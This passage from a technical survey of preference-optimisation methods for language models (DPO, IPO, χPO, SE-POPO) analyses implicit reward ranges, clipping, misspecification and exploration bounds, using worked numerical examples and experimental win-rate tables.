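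HyPO limits the average log ratio but does not provide a V_max. Song and colleagues calculate that with a KL divergence of K, the ratio π/π_ref can be as large as about exp(K/π(y|x)). If K is 20 and the policy gives a particular response 10% of the time, that response's log ratio could be about 200.

### Why preferred responses can become less likely

DPO often makes the preferred response less likely during training. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. In the numerical example that introduced the DPO loss, the preferred response ended at 4% and the rejected one at 1%. If they had fallen to 0.04% and 0.01%, their ratio would be unchanged, so the loss would be the same, but 99.95% of the probability would be on other responses.

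Separable data can keep pushing down the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses, because the gap between them can grow as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster. According to *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Fisch and colleagues showed in 2024 that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity in magnitude and often leave even preferred responses with almost no probability.

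But a preferred response can also become less likely when the range is bounded and training works well. Song and colleagues prove that if rewards and policies depend linearly on known features of the responses, DPO can lower the probability of every response in the data and raise that of the best response, which is not in the data. For example, suppose three responses to a mathematics problem contain zero, one and two correct steps and have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. All three are equally likely under π_ref, but the dataset contains only a comparison of the first two. If the policy's log ratio is linear in the number of steps, then at β = 0.1 each extra step multiplies a response's relative probability by e^10, or about 22,000. The probability of the two-step response rises from 33% to 99.995%, and that of the one-step response, which annotators preferred, falls from 33% to 0.005%.

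No implicit reward gap in this example exceeds 2, and the new policy is nearly optimal. If the unseen response had been a bad one that only appeared to have two correct steps, the same training would have produced a terrible policy. The falling probability of preferred responses therefore does not show whether the implicit reward's range is unbounded or whether quality has dropped. A more informative test is to sample from the trained model and evaluate the responses that became more likely.

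### Reversed rankings at a bounded range

Yang and colleagues study how likely the preferred response is relative to the rejected one under a single policy, whereas the implicit reward compares the policy with π_ref. For the optimal policy,

log(π_β(y|x)/π_β(y'|x)) = log(π_ref(y|x)/π_ref(y'|x)) + (r(x,y) − r(x,y'))/β.

If the rejected response is sufficiently more likely than the preferred one under π_ref, it is also more likely under the optimal policy. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and both have an average log probability of −0.5 per token under π_ref. The first term on the right is then −50. A 95% preference adds 29 at β = 0.1, for a total of −21, so the rejected response is still about a billion times as likely as the preferred one. Yet the implicit reward gap is 2.9, the correct value for a 95% preference. Wills and colleagues measure how often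 the implicit reward is higher for the response that annotators prefer, and a policy can score perfectly on that measure while still giving the rejected response more often.

Yang and colleagues estimate that 45.5% of the pairs in a common dataset have this reversed order under the optimal policy, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and β = 0.1. The estimate depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. Their average for (r(x,y) − r(x,y'))/β is 0.20, which implies an average reward difference of 0.02 and a preference of 50.5%. Annotators' real preferences are probably stronger. If every pair had a 95% preference and the reference model's log ratios between responses followed a normal distribution with the reported standard deviation of 46.7, about 23% of pairs would be reversed. Some reversals reflect only differences in length, as in the example.

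Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives whenever π_β gives the labelled loser a higher probability than the winner. Their proof does not support this. The derivation of DPO never uses the order of the two probabilities, as they acknowledge in an appendix. To show that the objectives differ, they start from π_β, make the labelled winner more likely and observe that the DPO loss falls. The loss falls because the dataset records the same winner every time, which makes the data separable. It would also fall if π_β already favoured the winner. If the labels instead vary as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, π_β minimises the expected loss whichever response it favours.

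Their analysis of the gradient is more useful. In the example, making the preferred response as likely as the rejected one requires an implicit reward gap of 5. At that gap, the weight σ(−g) on the comparison's gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007, so training may stop before the order changes. Yang and colleagues observed many such pairs in their DPO runs. So on separable data, the actual gap may remain too small to change the model's ranking, even though an infinite gap would minimise the loss.

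Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), subtracts a positive margin from the gap inside the loss, so training must reach a larger gap and the required V_max increases. To test it, they corrupted the reference model by fine-tuning it on 20% to 40% of the rejected responses, then trained on the remaining comparisons. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 15.5% to 17.2% for DPO and 24.3% to 27.6% for CPO. They give no DPO result for an uncorrupted reference with the same judge, so the experiment does not show how much the corruption lowered DPO's win rate. With an ordinary reference model and an earlier judge, CPO led DPO by only 1.5 percentage points (26.6% to 25.1%).

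A small KL divergence from π_ref, like a small V_max, does not guarantee that a policy ranks a particular pair correctly. If π_ref gives the preferred response 0.2% of the time and the rejected one 0.1%, a policy that swaps these probabilities has a KL divergence of 0.0007 from π_ref. Its implicit reward gap for the pair has the wrong sign, but is only −0.14 at β = 0.1.

### Failures that also affect bounded methods

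Circular preferences cause errors even when the implicit reward stays at zero. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. By symmetry, the DPO loss is lowest when all three implicit rewards are equal, so DPO returns π_ref. It then gives each response a 50% chance of winning any comparison, although predicting each pair separately would be right 80% of the time. Wills and colleagues measure this inconsistency by adding the log odds of the preferences around a triangle of responses. The sum is zero for every triangle exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds, and here it is 4.2. They prove that a larger network can reduce the error from limited capacity but cannot remove the error from these inconsistencies. Their analysis assumes finite log odds, so it excludes unanimous preferences.

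IPO's loss sets a finite target for the gap even on separable data, so IPO provides a rough check on how much of DPO's trouble comes from the infinite target. It does not solve the coverage problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that if the data cover only two of three responses, IPO's loss fixes the ratio of those two responses' probabilities but does not constrain the third's probability. Song and colleagues prove that IPO's KL divergence can be infinite for the same reason.

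IPO also had some of DPO's problems in tests on trained models. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training on unrelated preference data with either method significantly reduced scores on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Because IPO's target is finite, an unbounded target cannot be the only cause of that decline. In Yang and colleagues' 2026 comparison on Llama 3, IPO trailed DPO on both AlpacaEval 2 (a length-controlled win rate of 20.4% against 25.1%) and Arena-Hard (26.9% against 28.9%). At ordinary training settings, then, replacing the infinite target with a finite one did not by itself produce a better model.

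## Measuring and limiting the range

IPO's finite target applies only to pairs in its dataset, whereas V_max covers every response a model could give. Xie and colleagues say V_max can be measured and controlled in practice, and Huang and colleagues agree, giving clipping as an example of control. Anyone with access to both models can compute the gap in implicit reward between two given responses, but the largest gap over all responses is much harder to establish, and the clip in χPO's loss does not limit it.

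### Computing an implicit reward gap

The implicit reward gap can be measured on a prompt and two responses held out from training. The trained model and the reference model are each run over both responses, and the log probabilities of the tokens are summed. The difference between the two models' totals for a response is its log ratio, and the two log ratios give the implicit reward gap. Because no text is generated, this takes less compute than training, but the totals need adequate numerical precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, neighbouring values around 300 are 2 apart, so rounding two such totals can shift their difference by up to 2.

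Modest changes per token add up to large implicit rewards. Suppose a response has 300 tokens and its log ratio averages 0.5 per token, so a typical token is about 1.65 times as likely under the trained model as under π_ref. The log ratio of the whole response is 150, and at β = 0.1 its implicit reward is 15. If a second response has 100 tokens and an average of −0.2, its implicit reward is −2 and the gap between the two is 17. A 95% preference corresponds to a gap of 2.9, so this gap is nearly six times as large. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of V_max, so raising V_max from 2.9 to 17 multiplies that number by about 34.

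In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) use such measurements as an input to training. They divide the training prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary policies, each on four of the groups. For each comparison, they compute the gap using the policy that did not see its prompt. They leave out comparisons that exceed the length limit because truncating them would remove part of the sum.

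Response length can also distort the results. For example, two prompts may have the same average response length and the same gap per token, but lengths that vary more for one prompt. The whole-response gaps then vary more for that prompt too, even though the preferences are the same. Measured gaps are therefore easier to interpret alongside the response lengths.

### Why a sample gives only a lower bound

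V_max is at least as large as any gap in a sample, but it may be much larger because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^901 possible responses of 200 tokens. If 10,000 independently sampled pairs contain no gap above 10, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.03% of such pairs have a gap above 10, but the sample does not limit how large those gaps could be.

A policy that has memorised one training response can give it a very high implicit reward, but held-out comparisons on other prompts will never include that response. Held-out data are the right choice for testing how well a policy predicts preferences. The training comparisons, where training widened the gaps in implicit reward, and responses sampled from the trained policy are better places to look for the largest gap.

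Sampling can also give a lower bound without a search for extremes. Draw y from the trained policy π and y' from π_ref. The average implicit reward gap between them is

β · ( KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π) ).

V_max is a maximum, so it is at least as large as this average. The larger DPO model that Song and colleagues trained on summaries had a KL divergence of 69. With that divergence, V_max is at least 6.9 if β is 0.1 and at least 3.45 if β is 0.05. Adding the second KL term would raise both bounds.

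### What the proofs need from the trained policy

The offline theorems assume a bound for every policy in the class, but their proofs use it only for the policy that training returns. The Hellinger distance bound covers the whole class without V_max, which enters only when the proofs convert probabilities to rewards for the returned policy. V_max can therefore be the larger of R_max and that policy's largest gap. This makes the claim about measurement more plausible, because a developer can examine one model after training instead of bounding a class in advance. XPO still requires a value before training, because its optimism weight α depends on V_max.

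The χPO proof uses V_max to bound the average amount by which learned gaps fall outside the interval from −2R_max to 2R_max, so it does not need the largest gap either. The average is over pairs with one response from the policy under study and one from π_ref. A developer can estimate it for the trained policy by sampling such pairs. A gap of 1,000 that occurs once in a million pairs raises V_max to 1,000 but adds only 0.001 to the average.

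This estimate still requires a value for R_max. The proof also requires the same average for the comparison policy, which a developer may be unable to sample from. The measurement is most useful when the comparison policy is one the developer can sample from, such as an earlier model.

### Clipping the gap inside the loss

χPO's loss on a comparison is −log σ(clip(g)), where g is the implicit reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and clip limits g to between −2R_max and 2R_max. If R_max = 1, every gap above 2 has a loss of 0.127 and a gradient of zero, so that comparison no longer widens the gap. On one-sided data, χPO can therefore reach its lowest possible loss at a finite gap, whereas DPO's loss would keep falling as the gap grew.

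The clip has the same effect on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. Every gap below −2 has a loss of 2.127 and no gradient. Without the clip, a gap of −3 would receive 95% of the maximum gradient weight, so the clip removes the correction where the policy's error is largest. Training starts from a gap of zero, so a pair reaches this region only if updates from other comparisons push it there. The flat region helps when the label is wrong, because it limits the effect of a single mislabelled comparison.

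Clipping the reward gap in the loss does not bound the policy. With a clip at 2, a gap of 2,000 has the same loss as a gap of 2, and training on other comparisons can keep widening the gap because all comparisons update the same weights. The clip also applies to each comparison separately. If y₁'s reward is 2 above y₂'s, and y₂'s is 2 above y₃'s, then y₁'s is 4 above y₃'s, even though the clip never took effect. Responses outside the dataset do not enter the loss, so the clip does not limit their rewards either.

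V_max remains in the theorem because these gaps are unbounded. The proof has to remove the clip because it relies on the trained policy being optimal for its own implicit reward, and clipped gaps may not correspond to any reward. Suppose three responses have implicit rewards of 0, 1.5 and 3, and gaps are clipped at 2. The two gaps between neighbours stay at 1.5, but the gap between the first and last responses falls from 3 to 2. No reward function has these three gaps, because the two smaller ones add up to 3, so no policy has them as its implicit reward gaps.

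The proof also requires a clipping threshold above R_max. If the threshold were R_max, a pair with a true gap of R_max and a learned gap of 100 would have a clipped error of zero, and the data would contain no sign of the problem. If a developer underestimates R_max, the clipped model can be unable to represent strong preferences. With an estimate of 1, for example, it cannot predict any preference above 88%, even if annotators agree 95% of the time.

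The clip does not improve the order of the error bound, because the two-case argument for converting probabilities into rewards already gives a factor of V_max · e^(R_max) without it. Huang and colleagues expect clipping to help in practice, but their summarisation experiments provide little evidence about a clip at 2R_max. The only clip range they list limits the first part of the link, to prevent numerical problems, and the logarithmic term is not clipped. With β = 0.05 and that term at full weight, a log ratio of −1,000 still contributes −50 to the implicit reward.

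Their theoretical alternative is to remove from Π every policy with an implicit reward gap above 2R_max for any prompt and any pair of responses. The optimal policy would remain in Π, and V_max would fall to 2R_max. This would limit the gaps themselves, including those between responses that no annotator has seen. But it is an argument about what the data could support in principle, since nobody can check every possible response from even one network.

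### Limits on the pairs in the dataset

Label smoothing treats every label as if it might be wrong with probability ε. The loss on a comparison becomes

−(1 − ε) · log σ(g) − ε · log σ(−g).

If the same response wins every comparison of a pair, this loss has its minimum at g = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1. Gaps larger than this increase the loss. The loss is at least ε|g|, and before training it is log 2, or 0.693. So if training does not raise the average loss, the average |g| over the training data is at most 0.693/ε, or 6.9 for ε = 0.1.

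Smoothing introduces a bias when the labels already reflect the annotators' true preferences. If y wins 95% of the comparisons, smoothing with ε = 0.1 changes the target probability to 86% and the optimal gap from 2.9 to 1.8. The policy that minimises the expected loss is then not the optimal policy π_β, even with unlimited data.

The loss in IPO, the method of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, is the squared difference between the log-ratio gap and 1/(2β). Multiplied by β², this becomes

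(g − ½)².

IPO's target for the implicit reward gap is therefore ½ for every comparison, whatever β is. If y wins a share p of the comparisons with y', the best gap for that pair is p − ½, so unanimous labels give 0.5 and a 95% preference gives 0.45. The loss penalises overshooting, and a gap of 3.5 has a loss of 9, compared with 0.25 before training. If training does not raise the average loss, the root-mean-square gap in the training data is at most 1. IPO does not use the Bradley–Terry model to turn gaps into preference probabilities, so its gaps are not comparable with DPO's, and the DPO error bounds do not apply to it.

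Neither method bounds the gap between responses that annotators did not compare directly. Suppose a prompt has six responses, and annotators compare only neighbours in the ranking and always agree. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 then sets each of the five gaps to 2.2, so the first and last responses differ by 11. Under IPO, they differ by 2.5. If a response appears in no comparison, neither loss limits its implicit reward.

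### Limits on every response

One way to restrict the policy itself is to mix it with the reference policy during generation. For each response, the system samples from π_ref with probability λ and from the trained policy otherwise. Every response then has at least λ times its probability under π_ref, so its log ratio is at least log λ. The mixture does not impose a similar upper limit, because the trained policy can still make common a response that is very rare under π_ref. If the system instead chooses between the two models at every token, the lower limit is log λ per token, or L · log λ for a response of L tokens.

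Another option is to limit how far training can change the model's logits, the scores it converts into next-token probabilities. Suppose every logit stays within c of the reference model's value. A token's log ratio then lies between −2c and 2c, because its score can rise by c while every other token's score falls by c, or the reverse. Over L tokens, the log ratio lies between −2cL and 2cL, so it is bounded above and below, but the range grows with length. The method also requires the reference model's logits during generation, which adds computation.

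The table gives the limits on a response's implicit reward for β = 0.1 and 200 tokens.

| Restriction | Lowest implicit reward | Highest implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mix whole responses, λ = 1% | −0.46 | −β log π_ref(y\|x) |
| Mix at every token, λ = 1% | −92 | −β log π_ref(y\|x) |
| Change logits by at most 0.1 | −4 | 4 |
| Change logits by at most 14.5 | −580 | 580 |

The last row shows how large a logit change the optimal policy may need. A single token can decide the whole reward, for instance when it is the "yes" or "no" at the start of an answer. If R_max is 2.9, the log ratios of two competing tokens must then be able to differ by R_max/β, or 29, which requires logit changes of up to 14.5 in either direction. Any smaller limit excludes the optimal policy for some rewards. However, a limit of 14.5 at every token allows implicit reward gaps of up to 1,160 between responses, which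 is 400 times the true range.

### When a limit excludes the optimal policy

The effect on quality of a limit that is too tight for realizability can range from negligible to severe. Suppose a prompt has two responses whose rewards differ by 2.9, and β = 0.1. If V_max is only 1, training can multiply the odds of the better response by at most e^10, or about 22,000. When π_ref gives each response half the time, the restricted policy can give the better one 99.995% of the time, and the limit lowers expected reward by about 0.0001. If π_ref instead gives the better response once in a million times, the restricted policy can give it only 2.2% of the time. The optimal policy would give it almost always, so the limit lowers expected reward by about 2.8.

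These figures describe the best policy that the limit allows, but DPO may return a worse one. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the policy class does not contain the optimal policy, DPO with unlimited data returns the policy whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, measured by the KL divergence for each pair, weighted by the number of comparisons of that pair. Under realizability, some policy in the class makes every divergence zero, so the weights do not matter. Without realizability, no policy in the class can match all pairs at once, so the policy DPO returns depends on how often annotators compared each pair.

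In one example, three responses have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and π_ref produces each with probability 1/3. The policy has a single parameter θ. Relative to the worst response, it multiplies the middle one's probability by e^θ and the best one's by e^(−θ), so it cannot make both more likely. If nearly all comparisons are between the middle and worst responses, DPO raises θ to fit them, which makes the best response less likely. The table shows the results for this case and others, with β = 1 and unlimited, perfectly labelled data.

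| Policy | Best | Middle | Worst | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost only middle against worst | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | 48% | 21% | 31% | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| DPO, almost only best against worst | 87% | 2% | 12% | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| Best available on the penalised objective | 67% | 9% | 24% | 2.42 | 2.15 |

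In the second row, DPO makes the policy worse than the reference, even though every response is well covered and the labels contain no systematic errors. RLHF with the true reward would choose the policy in the last row. Gopalan and colleagues point out that this policy's expected reward cannot fall below the reference policy's, because RLHF could always choose the reference policy and incur no penalty.

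The failure occurs because the policy has only one parameter and so cannot represent the true reward. A restricted range is not the cause, since the largest implicit reward gap in the second row is 2, the same as the true range. Real networks have billions of parameters, but there are far more possible responses, so Gopalan and colleagues expect misspecification to be normal.

Their result about the closest predictions holds for any set of implicit rewards, so it also applies when the only restriction is a limit on the gaps between them. For example, the three probabilities could vary freely with V_max set to 1, half the true range. If nearly all comparisons are again between the middle and worst responses, DPO matches their gap of 1 exactly. The best response can't be more than 1 above the worst, so it ties with the middle one. At β = 1, each of the two has a probability of 42%, whereas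 the optimal policy would give the best response 67% and the middle one 24%. The one-parameter policy reversed the order of these two responses, but the limit only makes them equal.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds trainable variables to the implicit reward gap inside the loss. These variables can account for differences in reward that the network cannot represent, and the method restricts them so that they steer the network towards RLHF's solution. In their experiments, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO. It does not control V_max, because the gap in the loss now includes the added variables as well as the policy's own implicit reward gap.

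### Changing the scale of the gap

Khorasani and colleagues change the gap's scale for each prompt instead of limiting its size. Their datasets record how strongly annotators preferred a response as well as which one they chose. The main version of their method replaces the gap g in the DPO loss by

(g − m)/q(x).

The margin m is larger for stronger preferences, so the gap must be larger to count as sufficient. A small network, fitted to the gaps from the five auxiliary policies, outputs the prompt scale q(x). A larger q makes the loss less sensitive around the margin. Keeping q between ½ and 2, with a geometric mean of 1, does not bound g, because for any fixed q the loss still falls towards zero as the gap grows without limit.

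Choices alone cannot separate the size of a reward gap from the noise in annotators' judgements, because doubling both leaves every preference probability unchanged. R_max is therefore the range of the true reward relative to annotator noise, and prompts with less noise have a wider range even if the difference in quality is the same. Known margins can fix the scale if a prompt has several suitable comparisons. Most prompts in the paper's data have only one pair of responses, which is why the paper fits a single network across prompts.

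Another version of DPO divides each response's log ratio by the number of tokens in the response. If a 300-token response has a normalised log ratio of 0.5, its total log ratio is 150. A limit on the normalised value would therefore allow V_max to grow with length. Dividing by length also has the same effect on the loss as using a smaller β for longer responses, so the derivation of DPO from a single KL penalty no longer applies.

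The table compares versions of the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. It gives each version's win rate against ordinary DPO on two sets of prompts, with a reward model as the judge.

| Method | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Margin only | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Margin and learned scale | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| Margin and length normalisation | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| Margin, length normalisation and learned scale | 68.0% | 65.3% |

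The learned scale adds about one percentage point without length normalisation, which is well within the uncertainty, and about nine points with length normalisation on the larger set. The larger set is the better test because Khorasani and colleagues selected the final version partly on the smaller one. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the full method had a length-controlled win rate of 21.6%, compared with 17.8% without the learned scale and 16.4% for DPO.

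All these results come from one random seed, and the confidence intervals do not include variation between training runs. The full method also requires five extra training runs to fit the scale. The gains suggest that the relative weight of different comparisons matters, but the experiment does not test whether a narrower range of gaps improves a model.

Rescaling can also hurt performance. Khorasani and colleagues tested β-DPO, an existing method that adjusts β during training. It won only 8.7% of comparisons with DPO on the larger set, and its responses were more than twice as long. The team did not fully retune every baseline, so poor settings may explain much of this result.

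## Avoiding the exponential cost of a wide reward range

Even a perfect limit on implicit rewards would leave the factor e^(R_max) in DPO's error bound. Xie and colleagues consider this factor unavoidable under the Bradley–Terry model, but Chen and colleagues prove that online training can avoid it under further assumptions.

### What a one-sided comparison reveals

If annotators almost always prefer one response to another, their choices show that it is much better but give little information about how much better. The statistical information that one comparison provides about a reward gap equals the slope of the logistic function at that gap, so the number of comparisons needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.5 is about 4 divided by the slope.

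| Reward gap | Win probability | Win probability at a gap 1 larger | Slope | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 0.018 | 230 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.99% | 0.00034 | 12,000 |

At a gap of 8, 12,000 comparisons contain about four losses, and the estimate depends almost entirely on those four.

The number of comparisons needed depends on the reward gap between the two responses being compared, which can be much smaller than R_max. Suppose a weak response has reward 0 and two good ones have rewards 7 and 8. The good responses beat the weak one 99.91% and 99.97% of the time, so comparing each with the weak one hardly distinguishes them. When annotators compare the good responses directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons are usually enough to identify it.

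### The choice of opponent

In online training, each comparison pairs a response from the current policy with one from an opponent policy. The opponent is π_ref in XPO and the current policy itself in online DPO.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that always comparing against a fixed, weak policy can delay learning for a number of rounds exponential in the maximum reward, R_max. Their example has three responses with rewards 0, R_max − 2 and R_max. The reference policy π_ref gives each of the two high-reward responses with probability 1/κ and otherwise gives the zero-reward one. With probability at least 1/64, an optimistic algorithm that always compares against π_ref stays short of the optimum for min{κ, e^(R_max)/2} rounds, which is about 1,490 when R_max = 8 and κ is large.

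During those rounds, both good responses win every comparison with the weak one. The algorithm gives the two good responses the same reward estimate and chooses each half the time. At β = 0.1, this policy is about 0.93 short of the optimum on the regularised objective. The algorithm only uses rewards between 0 and R_max, so V_max equals R_max and a tighter limit on implicit rewards would not help.

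Drawing both responses from the current policy can also fail. Li and Yan study VPO, an earlier algorithm that does this and measures its optimism relative to a fixed policy. In their example, one of three responses has reward 1, the other two have reward 0, and the fixed policy usually gives the best one. If the best response is missing from the first comparison, optimism raises the estimates for the other two. The policy then almost stops giving the best response, so annotators keep comparing the two bad ones. With probability at least 16%, VPO stays at least ½ short of the optimum for e^(R_max/β)/2 rounds, or about 11,000 at R_max = 1 and β = 0.1.

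Li and Yan's own algorithm compares each policy with the one from the previous round and measures optimism relative to the current policy. Its total shortfall over T rounds grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)) and depends only polynomially on R_max. At β = 1, halving the average shortfall takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times at the usual rate. They conjecture that removing the exponential factor requires this slower rate. Their theorem covers a single prompt, and its bound grows with the number of possible responses, so it gives no useful guarantee for a language model.

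*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a method that also searches for informative opponents, without assuming that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The method removes an exponential dependence on the KL-regularisation parameter, which is a separate problem from the one caused by a wide reward range.

### SE-POPO

Chen and colleagues call their algorithm Self-Exploring Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization (SE-POPO). It runs for K intervals of T rounds each and keeps the opponent fixed within an interval. The first opponent is π_ref. Each round has three steps:

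1. Draw a prompt, a response y from the current policy and a response y' from the opponent.
2. Ask an annotator which response is better, and add the comparison to the interval's data.
3. Choose the next policy in Π to maximise Σ log σ(implicit reward gap on comparison i) + α · (predicted win rate against the opponent).

At the end of an interval, the algorithm combines the policies from all T rounds into one that picks among them at random. This policy becomes the next opponent or, after the last interval, the final output.

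The second term in step 3 is the exploration bonus. Unlike XPO's optimism term, it is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. Once a policy's predicted win rate reaches 99.9%, a higher reward estimate adds almost nothing to the bonus.

The bonus is designed to keep preference regret small. This is the sum, over all rounds, of the difference between two win probabilities against the opponent, that of the best response y* and that of the current policy's response. Within one interval, Chen and colleagues bound it by a constant times

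√( d · T · log(T/d) · log(|Π|/δ) ) + β · T · KL(π* ‖ π_ref).

Here π* always gives the best response, and d is the number of features in the preference model. Neither R_max nor V_max appears. The paper's formula for α is the reciprocal of the value the proof requires. The correct α grows roughly as √T, and the proof then gives the stated bound.

### From win rates to rewards

A policy can have low preference regret and still earn much less reward than the best response. If the opponent's response has reward 0, a response with reward 7 wins almost as often as one with reward 8. Their win probabilities differ by 0.0006, while their rewards differ by 1, which is about 1,700 times as much.

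Chen and colleagues' main lemma excludes such cases by requiring the policy's response y to be at most 1 better than the opponent's response y'. Then

r(x,y*) − r(x,y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [ P(y* beats y') − P(y beats y') ].

For example, let y', y and y* have rewards 0, 1 and 8. The reward of y is 7 below that of y*, and their probabilities of beating y' differ by 0.269. The ratio of these differences is 26, well within the limit of 160.

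The proof resembles the earlier two-case argument for converting probabilities into rewards. Since y is at most 1 better than y', it beats y' less than 75% of the time. If y* beats y' more than 80% of the time, the two probabilities differ by at least 0.05. The reward shortfall is at most R_max, so it is at most 20 · R_max times this difference. If y* beats y' less often, there are two possibilities. If y beats y' less than 45% of the time, the probabilities again differ by at least 0.05. Otherwise, the relevant part of the logistic curve is steep.

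The intervals make the lemma's condition hold. Suppose R_max = 8, so that responses from π_ref may be up to 8 worse than the best. In the first interval, the lemma shows that a policy with low preference regret rarely gives a response that is both far from the best and less than 1 better than the opponent's. Nearly all of its responses are therefore within 7 of the best. This policy becomes the opponent, and the next interval reduces the distance to 6. After seven intervals, nearly all of the opponent's responses are within 1 of the best, so no response is more than 1 better than these. The lemma then applies to the eighth interval and bounds the reward shortfall in terms of that interval's preference regret.

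Each interval leaves a small share of responses behind, proportional to R_max times the average preference regret. Over R_max intervals the shares add up to a multiple of R_max², and each such response can cost up to R_max in reward. The final error is therefore proportional to R_max³/√T, which means that T must grow as R_max^6. With K equal to R_max, rounded up, the total number of comparisons for an error of ε is

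n = Õ( d · R_max^7 · log(|Π|/δ) / ε² ),

where Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

A polynomial can be larger than an exponential at moderate values. The table shows how many times more comparisons each bound requires when R_max rises and everything else is fixed. The largest R_max, 13.8, corresponds to a strongest preference of about 99.9999%.

| Growth of the data requirement | R_max from 2.9 to 6.9 | R_max from 6.9 to 13.8 |
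|---|---|---|
| e^(4R_max), published offline and XPO bounds | 8.9 million | 970 billion |
| e^(R_max), DPO bound from Hellinger distance | 55 | 990 |
| R_max^7, SE-POPO | 430 | 128 |

SE-POPO's bound grows far more slowly than the published bounds in both columns, but it grows more slowly than the sharper DPO bound only in the second column.

### What replaces the bound on implicit rewards

SE-POPO's theorem does not need V_max. The lemma relates true rewards to true preference probabilities, so the proof does not need to recover a reward from a learned probability. The policy class consists of the optimal policies for a class of reward functions. That class must contain the true reward, which has range R_max, but the other functions can have any range.

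The theorem requires preference probabilities to be linear in d known features of the prompt and the two responses. This is a strong condition under the Bradley–Terry model, where the preference probability is a logistic function of the difference in rewards, and so is not linear in the features even if the reward is. Giving every pair of responses its own feature would satisfy the condition, but d would then be the number of pairs. An appendix replaces d with a more general measure of complexity, which could also grow with the reward range.

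*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) assumes linear rewards instead of linear probabilities. Its bound on preference regret contains e^(O(S)), where S is the largest reward gap its model allows. The bound shows that switching from reward regret to preference regret does not automatically remove the exponential, but as an upper bound it does not prove that the exponential is necessary.

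β also has to be very small, because the term β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) enters the final error multiplied by R_max³. Suppose R_max = 8 and the best response has a log probability of −100 under π_ref, so that the KL divergence is 100. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 then requires a β of at most 0.000002.

### Experiments with the preference bonus

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds at β = 0.1, using a reward model instead of human annotators. The first two columns give win rates, judged by the same reward model, on prompts like those in training and on AlpacaEval's prompts. The other two columns give results from the benchmarks' own judges.

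| Method, after round 3 | Training-like prompts | AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.37% | 91.30% | 36.10% | 8.28 |
| XPO | 73.01% | 91.80% | 38.23% | 8.21 |
| SE-POPO | 73.33% | 92.42% | 40.12% | 8.39 |

These runs used a simplified bonus. Computing the full bonus requires new responses during optimisation, which was too slow, so the team kept only the part that lowers the probability of the opponent's responses. The runs also did not test the intervals, because every method used the current policy as the opponent. The team chose α for both XPO and SE-POPO by performance on AlpacaEval, the benchmark with the clearest gain.

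A separate test with iterative DPO compared the current policy and π_ref as opponents. After two rounds, the win rate over the starting model was 87% with either opponent. After three rounds, it was 91.2% with the current policy and 89.4% with π_ref. This fits the theory, because π_ref becomes a less informative opponent as the trained policy improves. However, the difference is small, and the table doesn't show how much results varied between runs.

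In a later comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the preference bonus scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval 2 (40.1 ± 0.7 against 38.2 ± 0.7), but the ranges overlapped on prompts like those used in training. Their own method, DEPO, adds a larger bonus for comparisons that differ from earlier ones and scored 41.6 ± 0.6 on AlpacaEval 2.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems, labelling the program that passed more tests as preferred. Such labels are nearly deterministic, so the effective reward range should be wide, but the preference bonus scored 0.2 percentage points lower than XPO at every difficulty level. On medium problems, the preference bonus scored 15.0%, XPO 15.2% and DEPO 18.8%. A wide reward range alone therefore did not give the preference bonus an advantage over XPO, although SE-POPO's intervals were not tested.

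### Why fixed data are different

SE-POPO obtains informative comparisons by requesting new ones, but a fixed dataset may contain no comparisons between the good responses. An example with three responses shows how much harm this does.

Suppose the weak response has reward 0 and the two good ones have rewards 7 and 8, but the developer doesn't know which good response is better. The reference policy gives each good response with probability e^(−8), about once in 3,000 samples, and the weak one otherwise. In a million comparisons between responses from π_ref, the two good responses are compared with each other 0.2 times on average. One of them is compared with the weak response about 1,340 times, and the weak response wins fewer than one of those comparisons on average. The Hellinger distance between the two possible versions of the dataset shows that no method can reliably identify the best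 response. Whatever loss it uses, every method gives some other response at least 26% of the time on average in at least one of the two versions.

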